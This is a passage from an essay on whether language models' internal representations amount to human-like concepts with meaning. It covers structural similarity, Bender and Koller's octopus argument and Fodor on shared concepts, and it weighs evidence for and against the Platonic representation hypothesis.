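In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell, arguing that Newman's objection fails to show that claims about structure are uninformative. Comparisons with language models avoid the simplest form of the objection because the researcher fixes the relation in advance, usually as cosine similarity, so a match can fail and often does. But the researcher still chose the relation, so they need separate evidence that the model uses it. Philosophers who explain representation by structural similarity often add the condition that the similarity be used. For example, a map represents a city partly because someone can use the match between them to find their way.

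Symmetry causes another problem. Suppose four colours lie on a plane, with red at (60, 0), green at (−60, 0), yellow at (0, 60) and blue at (0, −60). Red is 120 units from green and about 85 from each of the others. If we swap red and green, all six distances between the colours stay the same, so the distances can't determine which point is red.

Real colours are less symmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so swapping them would change their relations to other colours. This asymmetry helps explain how an algorithm could match 91 percent of GPT-4's colours with people's without labels. But even a unique match shows only which colour has which position in the structure, not that the model's states are about colours.

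A concept also applies to some things and not others, which is hard to derive from similarity. A bobcat is not a lion, however close the two are in a model's space. *Anxiety about the internal* makes this objection to comparisons of distance tables in neuroscience, arguing that similarity doesn't provide conditions that a thing either meets or fails to meet.

### Whether language models' words have meaning

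Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It manages small talk, but when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

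Current models can give sensible advice about bears, which shows that large amounts of text contain much more usable information than the octopus had. That doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because their claim is about meaning, which they distinguish from useful output. Critics therefore mostly disagree with them about what meaning requires.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a concept relates to others. On this view, a concept is a concept of a lion partly because of its connections to concepts such as animal, predator and mane. They argue that models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way, and that checking this requires examining how a model's internal states relate to each other, not just its design or training data. This makes comparisons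 like RSA directly relevant to meaning. But conceptual role has the same difficulty as Churchland's spaces, because two people's concepts never have exactly the same connections.

Anders Søgaard accepts that words must connect to the world, but argues that a model could connect them from structure alone. If the relations among words resemble the relations among things, the octopus could match its map of the words to its map of the world without being shown which word goes with which thing. The colour-matching result is a small example of this. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) say in *Back into Plato's Cave* that matching pictures with words in this way has worked only in restricted settings, such as sets of 100 image categories, and doesn't extend to realistic data.

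Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that what a word refers to can depend on the speech community instead of on what the speaker knows. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person who can't tell elms from beeches still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other speakers can tell them apart. A model's words might refer in the same way. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects both this reply and the one based on conceptual role. It argues that neither can replace a speaker's intentions, though people can still gain true beliefs from the outputs.

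*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding and argues that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, is essential to the problem. It concludes that a language model's internal states can have referential grounding, but that this would not imply that the model has a mind, understands language or is conscious.

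If what a word refers to depends on a community of speakers, conceptual structure matters less to reference than it first seems. Someone with very odd beliefs about elms can still refer to elms, so a low correlation between a model's representations and human concepts wouldn't show that the model's words fail to refer. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't make its words refer if the model doesn't belong to the community in the required sense.

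### Identical or similar concepts

Fodor held that concepts must be public, meaning different people can have the very same concept. Otherwise it is hard to explain how people agree or disagree. If one person says that whales are fish and another denies it, they contradict each other only if they mean the same by "whale" and "fish".

Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity can't replace identity. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if he is only in a coma. The same problem affects explanations of behaviour. If Ann wants a diamond, her belief that a shop sells diamonds explains why she goes there, but a belief that it sells only similar stones would not. Also, when two things are similar, they are similar in some particular respect, and that respect can determine what a person does.

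Studies of people make it hard to hold that concepts must have identical structure to count as shared. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Louis Martí and colleagues (2023) collected similarity ratings and property judgments for animals and politicians. They grouped people who gave similar answers, then estimated how many groups a larger population would contain, using a statistical method from ecology for estimating the number of species. They found at least 10 to 30 variants of the concept behind even a common noun. People were largely unaware of this variation and overestimated how many others shared their own concepts.

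If a concept has variants with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that two randomly chosen people have the same one is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a concept has 10 equally common variants, the chance that two randomly chosen people have the same one is 10 percent. With 30 variants, it is about 3 percent. The chance is higher if some variants are more common than others. The number of variants depends on how small a difference counts, so there is no single correct figure.

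People whose concepts of a penguin differ can still talk about penguins, because they refer to the same birds. This suggests that referring to the same things is easily confused with having similarly structured concepts. Fodor's examples of truth and disagreement mainly require people to refer to the same things. Typical inferences and similarity judgments depend more on conceptual structure, which is only roughly alike across people. Agreement scores measure this structure, so it would be unreasonable to require a model to match people more closely than they match each other.

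### Three explanations of agreement

Training on text may make models agree with humans because text records human judgments. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that a language contains thousands of abstractions that people developed over generations, so a model that learns to predict text learns "the world through human eyes". They give the example of number words, which few people could invent. People who lack them have difficulty representing exact quantities, even in a society that uses numbers.

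Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, adds that language is extremely compressed. Half a minute of very low-quality video takes about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes about 3. He argues that this compression makes general reasoning feasible for a computer, because language keeps the facts people care about and leaves out most other details. A model trained on text therefore learns from information that people have already selected.

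People and models may also agree because text describes the world, so both have learned about the same things. For example, months form a circle in models because the use of many words varies with the season, and seasons exist regardless of human judgment.

These two explanations are hard to separate with ordinary data. For example, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports that models organise concepts much as WikiData does, and that larger and better models match it more closely. WikiData is a database of facts about the world, but people chose its categories and decided what to include.

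The third explanation is that capable learning systems tend to reach the same representation, whatever data they learn from. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that pictures and text are partial records of one reality, and that networks approach a shared statistical model of it as they improve. López-Cardona and colleagues describe two of the reasons Huh's team gives: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and large networks tend towards simple solutions.

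### Evidence for and against convergence

Huh and colleagues compared models of pictures with models of text on 1,024 images and their captions. For each item they found its k nearest neighbours in each model, and calculated the share that both models had in common:

score = (neighbours in both lists) / k

Suppose a picture model places a photograph of a lion nearest to those of a tiger, a leopard and a dog, and a language model places the lion's caption nearest to those for the tiger, the leopard and a zoo. Two of the three nearest neighbours match, so the score is 2/3. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours (k = 10) and found that better language models had higher scores with picture models.

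Koepke and colleagues show how much this depends on the small number of items. With 1,024 items, the closest match for a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions, a picture model may find a photograph of a car in the same position, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched larger collections, using the picture model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

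| Items searched | Shared neighbours, k = 10 | Shared neighbours, k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Agreement between two picture models, or between two language models, did not show this drop. Agreement between pictures and text also stayed stable when k was kept at 1 percent of the collection as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that recent language models no longer gain much agreement with picture models as they improve.

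The remaining overlap of 0.8 percent is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. This is evidence of some shared structure, but the overlap is far too small to indicate a single representation.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem, which is that some scores rise with model size even if two models have nothing in common. Take CKA between two sets of vectors made of unrelated random numbers. With n items and d entries per vector, its expected value is roughly

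CKA ≈ d / (n + d)

For 1,024 items, this gives a score of 0.2 for vectors with 256 entries and 0.8 for vectors with 4,096. The effect is smaller in real models, whose vectors vary mostly in a limited number of directions, but wider models still have an advantage. Deeper models also have an advantage, because researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score. When compared with a 12-layer model, another 12-layer model has 144 possible pairs of layers, while an 80-layer model has 960.

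Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one model and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. After the correction, CKA and similar measures of overall structure no longer showed much convergence as models grew. The models still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are near each other. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing 10 neighbours out of about 1,000 items still measures only broad categories.

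Later work makes general claims about convergence look less well defined. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that what two models share depends on which criteria of similarity they meet, and that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models meet reliably. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) found that convergence also varies from item to item. The researchers measured how far vision models agree about each picture and used this to select pictures that raised or lowered agreement between vision and language models.

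Brain recordings offer another test, because brains and models learn about the same reality. López-Cardona and colleagues reason that if both converge on the same representation of it, more capable models should match the recordings better. They conclude that the studies they review support this prediction, but the support is weak, given the plateaus in brain scores and the comparisons with untrained models.

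### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about cases in which human judgments, the world and the training data come apart.

| Case | Text records judgments | Text records the world | Capable learners converge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most people are wrong about something | models repeat the error | models are mostly right | better models are right |
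| Languages divide a domain differently | models differ by training language | models differ little | differences shrink as models improve |
| Training data contain no language | only broad agreement with people | agreement where the data cover the same facts | agreement grows with ability |

Existing evidence somewhat supports the view that text records human judgments. Models made human-like errors about the direction from San Diego to Reno, and GPT-4 distinguished dark from light blue when it answered in Russian. Lupyan and colleagues also cite a study in which adding language to the training of image networks made their representations match human visual representations much better. If training on pictures alone led to the same representation, adding language should have made little difference.

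But models can have fairly accurate information about places even when their answers contain the errors people make, which fits the view that text records the world. Both explanations may therefore be right about different parts of the same model.

There is less evidence that convergence explains detailed agreement with people. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than several weaker models did, and larger models often predict reading times worse. Convergence could still explain agreement on broad categories, since animals and vehicles differ in so many ways that almost any learner would separate them. But people decide what to photograph and how to describe it, so the evidence from photographs is not independent of them. Recordings from automatic sensors would be a better test, especially for a system that had never processed labels or captions.

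### Room for other concepts

None of the three explanations implies that training on language gives a model only human concepts. Training rewards correct predictions, so a model needs the distinctions that affect what people write. It can weight those distinctions differently than people do, and it can learn others that help with prediction. For example, Gemma's strongest pattern for US states separated names with two tokens from the rest, which has nothing to do with how people think about states.

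A model also has to predict text by people whose concepts differ. If a common concept has 10 or more variants, a model may predict best by learning several of them and using the context to choose. Its concept of a penguin could then include most human variants without being the same as any of them.

If capable learners do converge on a shared representation, models may not keep agreeing with people. People would still be approaching that representation too, and a model that got closer to it than they are would agree with them less. If text mainly records human judgments, training on it pulls models more strongly towards human concepts, but text also includes measurements, computer code and other material that few people could organise by themselves.

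Most current methods would have difficulty detecting concepts that a model has and people lack. A regression that predicts human ratings from a model's vectors can ignore everything in the vectors that has no human counterpart. This matters because, as in Fodor and Lepore's rock example, a model could match people on every dimension they have and still differ on one they lack. RSA would detect such a dimension only if the dimension had enough weight in the vectors. Researchers could also reverse the regression, predicting the model's vectors from human data, and then test whether the part they can't predict is noise or affects the model's answers.
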